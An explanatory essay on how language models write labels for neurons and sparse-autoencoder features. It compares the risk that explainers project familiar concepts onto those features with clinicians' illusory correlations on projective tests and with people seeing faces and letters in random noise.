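# When an explainer model projects familiar concepts onto neurons and features it does not understand

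## How language models write labels for neurons

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe in words what the parts inside another respond to. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking its internal computation into parts. The descriptions are usually a phrase or a sentence long. Researchers use them to search a network, and some want to base safety audits on them. Both uses assume that the description is about the network. But a language model will produce a fluent phrase for almost any evidence, including evidence it cannot make sense of, and in that case the phrase must be based on something other than the evidence.

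### Neurons, features and their numbers

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every neuron computes one number, its activation, at each token. A high activation means the neuron is responding strongly to something about that token and the text before it. The target model is the network whose internals researchers want to explain.

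Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron.

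A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the vector of activations x at some point in the target model and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises a large total of f values, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Each term of the sum is a feature. "Feature" will also refer to single neurons, since the labelling procedure treats each as one unit to explain.

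Researchers use language models to write labels because there are too many units to label by hand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The features don't come with names, so somebody had to look at the text that activates feature 31,164,353 in the largest SAE to find out that it responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is now the best known of these features. Studies that rely on manual inspection typically cover around a hundred features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

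### From activations to a label

The method in use today goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

Researchers first run a body of text, called a probe dataset, through the target model to see what activates each feature. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from the target model's training data. For each neuron they kept the five excerpts containing the highest activations, called its top-activating examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how they prepared the activations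 for the prompt by setting negative values to zero and converting the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 the excerpts token by token, with the number beside each token, and asked it for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 is the explainer here, and its description is the label.

The explainer receives only five excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 320 of the some 3.8 million tokens in the probe dataset, and all of them come from the extreme top of the neuron's range. It has no access to the target model's weights or to the neuron's downstream effects. The explainer itself infers the general concept from a few highlighted words. Verbalisers, such as the natural language autoencoders that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses, instead receive the activation itself and turn it into text.

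Bills and colleagues checked the label by simulation scoring. They gave it to a scorer, again GPT-4, which had not seen the neuron's activations and used only the label to predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token in further excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The test excerpts were either five random ones or five top-activating and five random ones.

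Most labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, a third of one per cent, had a label scoring 0.8 or more, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of about 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger target models. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did.

A label may score low because the explainer missed the pattern or because the neuron has no pattern that fits in a sentence. Bills and colleagues tried to find better units to explain, in an experiment summarised in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). They began with a random direction in activation space, had the explainer label it, adjusted the direction so that the label scored higher, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718,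 compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons, so the score depends heavily on the choice of unit. The result is less reassuring than it looks, though, because the procedure also adjusts the direction to fit the label.

### What has replaced the original recipe

Later pipelines follow the same steps in the same order but change nearly all the details. Lee and colleagues dropped the column of numbers and showed the explainer ordinary text, with the strongly activating tokens either listed or put in brackets. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the simplest of these layouts raised the average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the layout made no significant difference.

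The most influential successor, from the research group EleutherAI, is *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through their target models and, for each feature, gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to the explainer, the open model Llama 3.1 70B. They found that passages drawn from the feature's whole range of activations worked better than the strongest examples alone, because labels written from those tended to fail on weaker ones. They estimated that writing labels for a million features would cost about $200.

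Scoring had been the expensive part because simulation requires a prediction for every token. One version of simulation cost about thirty times as much as the two tests that Paulo and colleagues proposed to replace it. Both tests treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides in which passages the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

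The instructions that Paulo and colleagues give their scorer include a worked example of detection. The label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The scorer must answer 1 or 0 for each of five text fragments. The last column below adds the answers of an imaginary scorer that applies the first half of the label literally.

| Passage | Correct answer | Imaginary scorer |
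|---|---|---|
| Tight end Rob Gronkowski of the Patriots | 1 | 1 |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | 0 |
| Defensive end Isaiah Washington at a media day | 0 | 1 |
| Which videos are not eligible for ads | 0 | 0 |
| An offensive line, with its tackle and guard | 1 | 1 |

The imaginary scorer correctly identifies both active passages and two of the three inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83, while random guessing would average 0.5. Neither the third row nor the fifth mentions a tight end, yet the feature is supposed to be active on one and inactive on the other, and a careful reader who had only the label could hardly tell which.

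Fuzzing tests the same label on individual marked words. The right answer is 1 when the marks are around "tight end" in the Gronkowski passage, and 0 when they are around "defensive" and "to the" in the passage on Isaiah Washington. EleutherAI builds the test from passages that activate the feature, and in some of them moves the marks to randomly chosen tokens that do not activate it.

Real tests are larger. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Their labels had median scores of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. All of these scores miss some kinds of error. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among the original GPT-4 labels with the highest confidence.

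The scheme was still standard in late 2026, with variations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows Bills and colleagues closely but asks the scorer only whether an activation crosses a threshold. Zhang and Wang hide the size of the activations from the explainer, limit the length of the label, and have the scorer rank three passages from weakest to strongest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two open models from the Qwen and Mistral families write labels and test each other's, partly on difficult passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Kim and colleagues, who depart furthest from full automation, collect labels from three explainers, apply three scores, and have a person review the disagreements.

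### An older route: labels from a fixed list

Image researchers had automated labelling some years earlier, without a language model. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with human annotations for more than a thousand concepts. The annotations mark objects, parts of objects, materials and colours mostly pixel by pixel, and scenes and textures for the picture as a whole.

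Their method runs every picture through an image network and records where each unit is active. It keeps only the strongest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations across the whole collection, which leaves a set of highlighted regions. It then compares these with the annotated regions for each concept on the list by computing intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area covered by either. Suppose a unit's highlighted regions cover 1,000 pixels, the regions annotated "dog" cover 3,000, and 500 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,500 pixels and the score is about 0.14. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they use the highest-scoring one as the label.

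This procedure calculates the label from the pictures and the list, without guesswork. But the list limits the labels a unit can receive, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score poorly. Such a unit either goes unlabelled or takes the name of a listed concept that happens to overlap with it enough.

In the paper's own check, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the highest layer tested, where units tend to respond to objects and parts, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what those units do. More than one label may also fit the same unit. For one unit in a network trained to recognise places, the method gave "crosswalk" and a human annotator wrote "horizontal lines".

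### Projection and the faults it resembles

A language model used as an explainer has a prior, meaning that it assigns some concepts a higher probability than others before it sees any evidence about the feature. Here, projection means producing a label whose content comes from that prior rather than from the feature's behaviour, and is unrelated to the linear algebra operation of the same name. Replacing the feature with a quite different one, while keeping the same explainer, should change a label that reports behaviour but would leave a projected label much the same.

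By this definition, a projected label can be true, because the explainer's guess is sometimes right. Other errors that are easy to mistake for projection can also make a label false.

A label may be too broad. Bills and colleagues found a neuron for "don't stop", active on "stop" after words like "don't" or "can't". An explainer that labels it "stop" omits the condition that such a word comes first. A label can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that the explainer, given the top examples, labeled as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to Buffy, the television character. The wider label had a detection accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

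A label for a polysemantic feature may cover only one of its meanings. "Korean text" would correctly describe part of what the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model does, but it would badly mislead someone who found that neuron active on a web request. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for its strongest activations, although most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. In both cases the named concept is part of the feature's behaviour, so the label is not a projection.

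An explainer can also miss a pattern that is present in the examples it is given. Kim and colleagues sort such failures by whether the label omits a shared form, such as a common prefix, or a shared context, such as a topic. Paulo and colleagues give an example with a feature for food and leftovers. The explainer wrote a good label when given the top examples, with a detection accuracy of 0.89. When given a mixed sample, it wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and detection accuracy fell to 0.54, barely above chance.

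That last case is hard to classify. Prepositions and articles occur in almost any English passage, so the explainer may have picked up something real but irrelevant. It may instead have used grammatical vocabulary because it tends to do so when nothing stands out, which would be projection. The label would read the same either way, so telling the two apart requires knowing what this explainer writes when there is no pattern to find.

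Kim and colleagues note that different explainers "encode different priors and linguistic biases" and often contradict one another about the same feature. With Broden, anyone who doubts a label can at least check the list of alternatives. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some neurons might stand for concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Such a feature would still get a label, because the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use requires the explainer to end its answer with an interpretation, whatever the examples look like. The label would be in good English and name something familiar, but that concept might be the explainer's rather than the target model's.

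## What projective tests revealed about their interpreters

Clinical psychologists had the same problem with projective tests. For much of the twentieth century, they assessed patients by asking them to say what an inkblot looked like or to draw a person, then interpreting the result. In the 1960s, Loren and Jean Chapman, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin, found that some of what clinicians saw in these results was only what they expected to see.

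### The test-taker's projection and the clinician's

The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published the inkblot test in 1921. An examiner shows the test-taker ten cards and asks what each blot resembles. Rorschach intended the test for diagnosing schizophrenia and doubted that it could assess personality in general. That wider use took hold after 1939, when the American social scientist Lawrence Frank introduced the term "projective methods" and set out the projective hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an inkblot has no correct interpretation, so people draw on their own needs, worries and memories to interpret it. Their answers should therefore reveal these, including some that they could not or would not report if a clinician asked. The Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, applies the same reasoning to a blank sheet of paper.

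*The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000), a critical review, distinguishes the hypothesis behind projective tests from Freudian projection, a defence mechanism by which people unconsciously attribute their own unwelcome traits to others. Laboratory studies offer little support for Freud's version. The tests need only the milder claim that personality and experience influence how people interpret ambiguous things, which hardly anyone disputes. Projection by an explainer model requires an even weaker assumption, that the model has a prior.

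In a projective test such as the inkblot test, the test-taker interprets the blot, and then a clinician interprets the answers. According to Scientific American (2001), the clinician rates the answers on more than 100 characteristics, such as whether the person used the whole blot or only a part, and whether most people see the same thing there. The clinician then has to decide what the ratings reveal about the patient. In *Test results are what you think they are* (1982), Chapman and Chapman suggested that these might be "projective tests in more ways than one", because clinicians could project their own preconceptions into their descriptions of patients.

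An explainer model, like the clinician, must infer what produced a few recorded responses. The target model corresponds to the patient, and its activations on the probe dataset correspond to the patient's answers. The patient's projections are harmless because the test is meant to elicit them, but the clinician's own projections are errors. They are hard for the clinician to notice because the finished report looks like a description of the patient.

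### Drawings paired with symptoms at random

The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. According to *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2021), 91% of the clinicians linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Researchers had already tested these links repeatedly and failed to confirm them.

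The clinicians might have learned the links from the test's manuals, which contain them. To see whether people could also arrive at them by looking at cases, the Chapmans recruited 108 psychology students who did not know the test. Each student examined 45 drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans took six such symptoms from the clinicians' answers and assigned them to the drawings so that no symptom was associated with any feature. Afterwards the students were asked what sort of drawing people with each symptom tended to make. They reported the links that the clinicians believed in, including unusual eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worries about manliness.

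Loren Chapman called this an illusory correlation. An observer reports a correlation between two kinds of event that are unrelated, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction.

The 1967 paper contains five further experiments, each ruling out a different explanation. Bowling Green State University's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003), a guide to this research, summarises all six.

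| Students | What the Chapmans changed | What the students reported |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | Nothing (the basic experiment) | The clinicians' links |
| 56 | Students examined the drawings on three successive days | The same links, no weaker |
| 44 | Students heard the test explained but saw no drawings | The same links |
| 38 | Features and symptoms that seem to belong together now tended to occur apart | The same links, though less strongly |
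| 41 | Students had more time, and a $20 prize for accuracy | The same links |
| 42 | Students had the same prize, and could sort the cards and take notes | The same links |

The 44 students who saw no drawings are the most informative group because their answers could only have come from expectation. Those answers matched the ones from students who had studied 45 drawings, so the second group could have reached its conclusions without looking at any. The Chapmans traced the expectation to associations between words, such as eyes with watchfulness and heads with brains. An equivalent check on an explainer model would be to request a label while withholding the activations.

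When the Chapmans reversed the correlation, students reported the expected links less often, but these reports still showed "surprisingly strong survival in the face of negative evidence". The students' answers therefore reflected both what they expected and what they saw. In the basic experiment there was no correlation to see, so the links they reported came from expectation alone.

The final experiment makes it unlikely that students remembered the drawings that fitted their hunches and forgot the others, because they could sort the cards into piles and count. A language model also has little need to remember its examples, since they are all in the prompt at once, but the human result suggests that this is not enough to prevent the same error.

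### Why matching cases mislead

Watts and colleagues explain illusory correlation with a four-cell table. The numbers below are invented, but they fit an experiment like the Chapmans', with 45 drawings, 15 of which carry the statement about suspiciousness.

| | Unusual eyes | Ordinary eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Described as suspicious | 5 | 10 |
| Not described as suspicious | 10 | 20 |

Unusual eyes appear in one third of the "suspicious" drawings (5 of 15) and one third of the others (10 of 30), so they don't help predict which drawings are "suspicious". But someone who looks mainly at the "suspicious" drawings with unusual eyes will find five that seem to confirm a link. Research on such judgements shows that people rely heavily on cases where both events are present and tend to neglect those where one or both are absent.

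For a neuron, the rows would be passages where it is active and passages where it is not, and the columns would be passages with and without some concept. An explainer that sees only top-activating excerpts, as in OpenAI's original method, has almost no data for the bottom row, only the inactive tokens within those excerpts. Five excerpts that all contain a certain kind of word may be weaker evidence for a label than they seem, because the word may be just as common in the rest of the probe dataset. A student in the Chapmans' experiment could have filled in the bottom row from the data, but the explainer has to estimate it from its general knowledge of text, so its prior again influences the label.

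### Valid signs that clinicians missed

In 1969 the Chapmans turned to the Rorschach test. They chose to study signs of male homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder, because earlier research had identified both valid and worthless ones. They asked 32 practising clinicians which answers to the blots they had noticed gay men giving. The clinicians named answers that mentioned the anus, genitals, feminine clothing or figures of uncertain sex, all of which heterosexual men gave just as often. Almost none named the two answers that research did support, a monster on the fourth card and a part-human, part-animal figure on the fifth. In a separate study, people rated the worthless signs as having a strong verbal association with homosexuality.

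The Chapmans then ran three experiments with students, again using invented cases. In one, neither the worthless nor the valid signs correlated with homosexuality in the materials, and the students reported the clinicians' worthless signs. In the next, the Chapmans made the valid signs correlate with homosexuality. The students still reported the worthless signs, even when the valid signs always accompanied homosexuality. In the last, the Chapmans removed the worthless signs and kept the correlation. The students then reported the valid signs, but they stopped reporting them when the Chapmans also removed the correlation.

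So the students could detect the true pattern, and missed it only when a more familiar one was available. This makes projection more harmful than a useless label, because the expected answer can keep people from finding the correct one. Something similar might happen when a feature responds to an unfamiliar property of text and its top examples also share a topic. The explainer would name the topic, and nobody would look for the property the feature actually responds to.

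*Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) tested the same idea on graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. People who did not know graphologists' claims studied 40 handwriting samples, each with an invented personality profile, and then judged how closely particular features and traits were related. In the first experiment, King and Koehler paired samples and profiles at random. In the second, they built in correlations of 0.98, which for some participants agreed with graphologists' claims (large writing went with egotism) and for others contradicted them (large writing went with modesty). In both experiments, judgements leaned towards the graphologists' claims even after accounting for the actual correlation. King and Koehler attributed the bias to the fact that words for handwriting and words for character often overlap in meaning,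 so that "regular" writing, for example, suggests a "reliable" writer.

Training does not seem to help much. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham on the MMPI, a questionnaire with ten clinical scales. The researchers paired the names of the scales with ten statements about behaviour so that no statement went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates still reported a link for six of the statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. The graduate students knew more about which statements ought to go with which scales, and the materials gave them no way to discover that those links were absent. One comparison of two student groups can't establish a general rule, but the result counts against assuming that a more knowledgeable explainer will project less.

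According to a 1984 review by Alloy and Tabachnik, which BGSU also summarises, people judge in line with their expectations when those are strong and the available evidence is weak. They follow the evidence when it is strong and they expect nothing in particular. When both evidence and expectation are weak, they make no judgement or make one with little confidence. A labelling prompt that requires an answer removes the explainer model's option of making no judgement.

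One remedy, blind judging, was already in use before the Chapmans' studies. Hooker (1957), in *The adjustment of the male overt homosexual*, argued that clinicians who know which group a test-taker belongs to cannot be expected to put their preconceptions aside. She therefore gave expert judges the test records of gay and heterosexual men without saying which were which, and the judges could not tell the two groups apart. Her method tests whether the records contain information that distinguishes the groups, which agreement among clinicians who already knew each man's group could not have established.

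### The dispute over the Rorschach

The Chapmans' results show how clinicians could come to believe in a Rorschach sign that doesn't work, but they don't prove that the test is worthless. Psychologists have argued for decades about which signs do work, partly because the test is so popular. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of American clinical psychologists used it at least occasionally, and an estimate that it is given 6 million times a year.

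John Exner restored the Rorschach test's reputation in 1974 with his Comprehensive System. It gave detailed rules for administering and scoring the test, and norms showing how ordinary people and various groups of patients answer. Exner wanted to replace the clinician's impressions with scores that anyone could compute and compare. His system became the most widely used in the United States, and the debate shifted to whether its scores measured what they were supposed to measure.

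In 2000 Lilienfeld and colleagues concluded that a few projective test scores were supported by evidence but the substantial majority were not. They counted a score as supported if several rigorous studies by independent research groups found that it was consistently related to a particular symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. Human figure drawings had even less support than the other tests they reviewed. They did not ask whether a test was valid in general, because a drawing may be a fair indication of artistic ability but no indication of mental illness.

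Their most striking evidence concerned Exner's norms. Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian had tested 123 adults in California who were not psychiatric patients, and about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. Twenty-nine per cent gave at least one "reflection" answer, in which a person sees a mirror image. Exner's system treats such answers as a rare sign of narcissism. Wood and colleagues combined 32 other studies of adults who were not patients, and again apparently normal people looked strikingly disturbed by comparison with the norms. Because the norms were faulty, a clinician who followed the rules correctly would have found illness in many healthy people. Critics could not trace the cause, because Exner's organisation had not published most of the underlying studies and said it could not release them in a usable form.

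The number of answers a person gave could also distort the scores. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something morbid as someone who gives 14, and one study of psychiatric patients found that several measures of disturbance rose with the number of answers. Some groups may therefore look more disturbed only because they give more answers.

Defenders of the Rorschach test received their best support in 2013, when Joni Mihura and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the Comprehensive System's 65 main variables. On average, the variables had a correlation of 0.27 with outside evidence of what they were meant to measure, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, but only 0.08 with people's descriptions of themselves. Thirteen variables had excellent support and 17 had good support, while 13 had little or none and 12 had no relevant studies. The best-supported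 variables mostly concerned perception and thinking, such as signs of disordered thought.

Wood, Garb, Lilienfeld and other critics replied in 2015. They accepted the case for the measures of disordered thinking and perception, and no longer asked clinicians to stop using the test for those purposes. But they argued that the meta-analysis had left out unpublished dissertations, and that including them weakened or eliminated the support for several measures of emotion. Mihura and colleagues disputed the reanalysis.

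Several of Exner's former collaborators had meanwhile built a successor, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS), which appeared in 2011. It keeps only variables with research support and compares test-takers with an international sample. Examiners ask for two or three answers per card so that talkative people do not look more disturbed. These changes address the critics' complaints and imply that much of the original criticism was right, since a system that needed new norms and fewer variables had been giving clinicians wrong answers for years.

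### Lessons for neuron labels

The history of graphology gives good reason to distrust agreement between interpreters. King and Koehler cite Geoffrey Dean's review of more than 200 graphology studies. Judges agreed closely when they measured objective features of handwriting, such as slant, with a correlation of 0.85. They agreed less about what the features meant, with correlations of 0.42 among graphologists and 0.30 among people without training. But these interpretations had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the writers' actual personalities, and the weaker studies may have inflated even that. People who share a language can share an illusion without ever meeting, because they associate the same words with each other. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, so when two explainers independently write the same label, the label is repeatable but may reflect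 a shared association. Disagreement is more useful, since at least one of two incompatible labels must be wrong or incomplete.

A second requirement, suggested by Exner's norms, is to know what the procedure yields in ordinary cases. A high score on the Schizophrenia Index looked alarming until enough healthy people had taken the test. Similarly, a plausible label with a detection score of 0.74 means little until one knows what the same explainer and scorer produce when there is nothing to find. Paulo and colleagues provide a partial baseline with their score of 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. That score measures how well a label written for another feature does, but an explainer that guesses after seeing the real examples may well do better. Null models, such as networks that have learned nothing, provide a stricter comparison.

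Lilienfeld and colleagues also point out that researchers usually test a sign on equal numbers of people with and without a condition, though in practice the condition is rare. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of people who have the condition and 20% of those who don't. In a study with 100 of each, 80 people have the sign and 60 of them have the condition, or 75%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition, 22 of every 100 patients have the sign and only 3 of them have the condition, or about 14%. Labels have nearly the same problem, because detection tests tend to use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, while most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on nearly all text. A label that does well on the test may still mislead someone who uses it to search ordinary text.

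Neuron labels differ from interpretations of projective tests in several ways, most of which make the labels easier to check. Psychologists could not observe a patient's personality directly, so they compared clinicians' reports with diagnoses, ratings and questionnaires, each with its own errors. Anyone with access to the target model can compute a feature's activation on as many new passages as they like. A researcher can write a passage designed to show that a label is wrong and get the result in seconds. Psychologists needed decades to establish which Rorschach scores worked, but a laboratory can repeat a comparable exercise for thousands of features in a day.

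Explainer models are also easier to experiment on than clinicians, who remember previous patients and cannot assess the same one twice with a fresh mind. The Chapmans had to recruit a new group of students for each variation of their experiment. With a language model, a researcher can start from the same state every time and change only the feature.

It would also be a mistake to assume that a language model errs for the same psychological reasons as people. The Chapmans' students had hunches about people, and other research on illusory correlation involves fear, stereotypes and selective memory. Those experiments don't show that the same causes operate in a language model, and the resemblance may be only in the outcome. A neuron also computes something definite, even if no short phrase describes it, while an inkblot has no hidden function for a viewer to identify.

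Being able to test a label helps only if someone runs the test and the test could expose the error in question. Researchers had tested most of the links in the Draw-a-Person manuals years before the Chapmans asked clinicians what they believed. The clinicians still believed in those links despite the results, presumably because their own patients' drawings seemed to support them.

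## Experiments on seeing patterns in noise

The Chapmans' experiment used real drawings that had no link with the symptoms. Other psychologists showed people random dots or played them hissing sound, suggested that the noise contained a letter, a face or a song, and recorded what the people reported.

Pareidolia is the perception of a meaningful object, most often a face, where there is none, such as in a cloud or the craters of the Moon. It is a common form of apophenia, the tendency to perceive meaningful connections between unrelated things. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the word apophenia in 1958 to describe the early stages of schizophrenia, but it now also covers everyday experiences, including illusory correlation. Someone who sees a face in a cloud usually knows that it is only a cloud, but most participants in the noise experiments did not know that they were seeing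 only noise, because the researchers had misled them.

### Seeing something and being willing to say so

A person who reports a face in random dots may have seen something like a face, or may just be quick to say yes. Experiments based on signal detection theory distinguish these possibilities by mixing trials that contain a target with trials that don't. A "yes" is a hit when the target is present and a false alarm when it is absent. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells the two kinds of trial apart, and response bias is how ready the observer is to say yes in general.

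The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The three observers below are invented.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Liberal | 98% | 50% | 2.1 |

All three observers can see the target about equally well, yet the liberal observer reports 25 times as many absent targets as the cautious one. When every trial is pure noise, there are no hits, so researchers can't calculate d′. They then can't tell from the share of false reports whether the noise looked like a face or the observer had a low threshold for saying yes. They therefore have to look at which images people accept as well as how many.

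### Recovering a letter that was never shown

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed observers white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of its neighbours, like the static on an old television. They asked the observers to detect the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. No image contained an S or a smile, but the observers "firmly believed" that they perceived them. According to *Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011), the study relied on a few dedicated observers over several sessions and gave them only spoken or written instructions, with no training images.

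Gosselin and Schyns then averaged the noise images the observer had accepted, pixel by pixel, did the same for the rejected ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, known as a classification image, showed the shape the observer had been looking for.

A smaller example shows where the shape comes from. Suppose an image is a row of three pixels, each equally likely to be dark or light, so there are eight possible images. The observer expects the pattern dark, light, dark and says yes whenever at least two pixels match it. The observer therefore accepts four images and rejects the other four.

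| Pixel | Dark in accepted images | Dark in rejected images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +½ |
| Middle | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −½ |
| Right | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +½ |

The last column reproduces the pattern dark, light, dark. But the eight images together have no pattern, since each pixel is dark in half of them. The pattern comes from how the observer sorted them, so psychologists say the method measures the observer's template, not the stimulus. An observer who expected light, dark, light would accept the four images that this one rejected, and every sign in the column would reverse.

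The same holds for large images. Let n be a noise image with normally distributed pixels and w the observer's template, and suppose the observer says yes when the match between them, w·n, exceeds some threshold. Only the part of each noise image that lies along the template affects the answer. The rest averages out to the same grey in both piles, so subtracting one average from the other leaves only a multiple of w. A lower threshold changes how many images go into each pile but not the shape of the difference, so response bias alone cannot produce a letter. Random button presses can't either, because they would leave two equally grey averages, as the cognitive science website cogsci.nl explains in an account of a later study by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns. Participants in that study were told that half of the noise images hid a face, and the averages for individual participants showed reasonably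 clear outlines of faces.

If an observer says yes without regard to the image, the answer comes entirely from expectation, but the method misses this because the subtraction shows no pattern. Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, found signs that people sometimes answer this way. They asked participants to look for a target in white noise with either a passive or an active strategy. False alarms were more common on images that happened to resemble the target, but only under the passive strategy. Laflamme and Enns took this to mean that participants using the active strategy were ignoring the noise and answering from memory. An explainer model could likewise exaggerate a faint pattern in its examples, or write a stock phrase unrelated to them.

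### Faces and letters in the same noise

In 2014 Liu, Li and colleagues published a brain-scanning study of pareidolia with 20 participants in China. According to Live Science's *Why It's Perfectly Normal to See Jesus in Toast*, participants first practised on images in which the faces became harder to see. They were then told that half of a new series contained faces, though all of the new images were noise. They did the same for letters in a session a week apart. Participants reported a face in 34% of the noise images and a letter in 38%, according to CBS News. To check that these reports reflected something in the images, the researchers compared the average of the images in which participants reported seeing something with the average of those in which they didn't, according to National Geographic.

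Rieth and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2014 study, ran a version without the scanner on 699 American undergraduates. The noise consisted of dark blobs of three sizes in random positions, and each image appeared for at most 600 milliseconds. The researchers warned participants that the task would become very hard, suggested that people who feel they are guessing can be quite accurate, and added: "You should respond with the presence of a face about half the time." The rates for the first experiment, on faces, were as follows.

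| Block | Images with a real face | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy practice | Half | 97% | 5% |
| Harder practice | Half | 96% | 6% |
| Practice on noise alone | None | – | 29% |
| Main test, 480 images | None | – | 39% |

These figures leave out the quarter of participants who did badly on the easy faces or reported fewer than five faces in the main test. With everyone included, the main figure was 32%. A few participants guessed the trick, but the vast majority told the researchers afterwards that they were convinced some of the images had contained a face.

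The noise was of the same kind throughout, so its resemblance to faces can't explain why false alarms rose from 5% to 39%. More likely, participants lowered their threshold for saying yes. They had been told that about half of their answers should be yes, and once the real faces disappeared, they could only approach that target by accepting noise. A figure like 34% therefore depends as much on the instructions as on perception.

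Bias does not explain everything. The experiment on letters used the same 480 noise images, and people reported a letter in 36% of them, so they could see faces or letters in the same blobs depending on what the researchers had asked for. The images accepted as letters tended to be dark in the centre, while the average of those accepted as faces had scattered dark patches and no recognisable face. A third experiment added an oval outline to every image, and this time the average had a rough pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. Rieth and colleagues suggest that without the outline people saw faces in different places, which blurred together in the average.

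Brain scans add some support. In earlier work by the same group, the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to most other objects, was active when people reported faces in noise. But that region is also active when people imagine a face or wait for one to appear, so its activity shows they had a face in mind, but not necessarily that they saw one.

### A song in white noise

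The "White Christmas" test does the same with hearing. Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001), in *Another white christmas*, had 44 undergraduates listen to white noise and press a button when they believed they heard Bing Crosby's recording of the song, which the researchers never played. Fourteen students, or 32%, pressed the button at least once. This figure isn't comparable to the 34% for faces, because it is the share of people who made any false report, while the 34% was the share of images that drew one.

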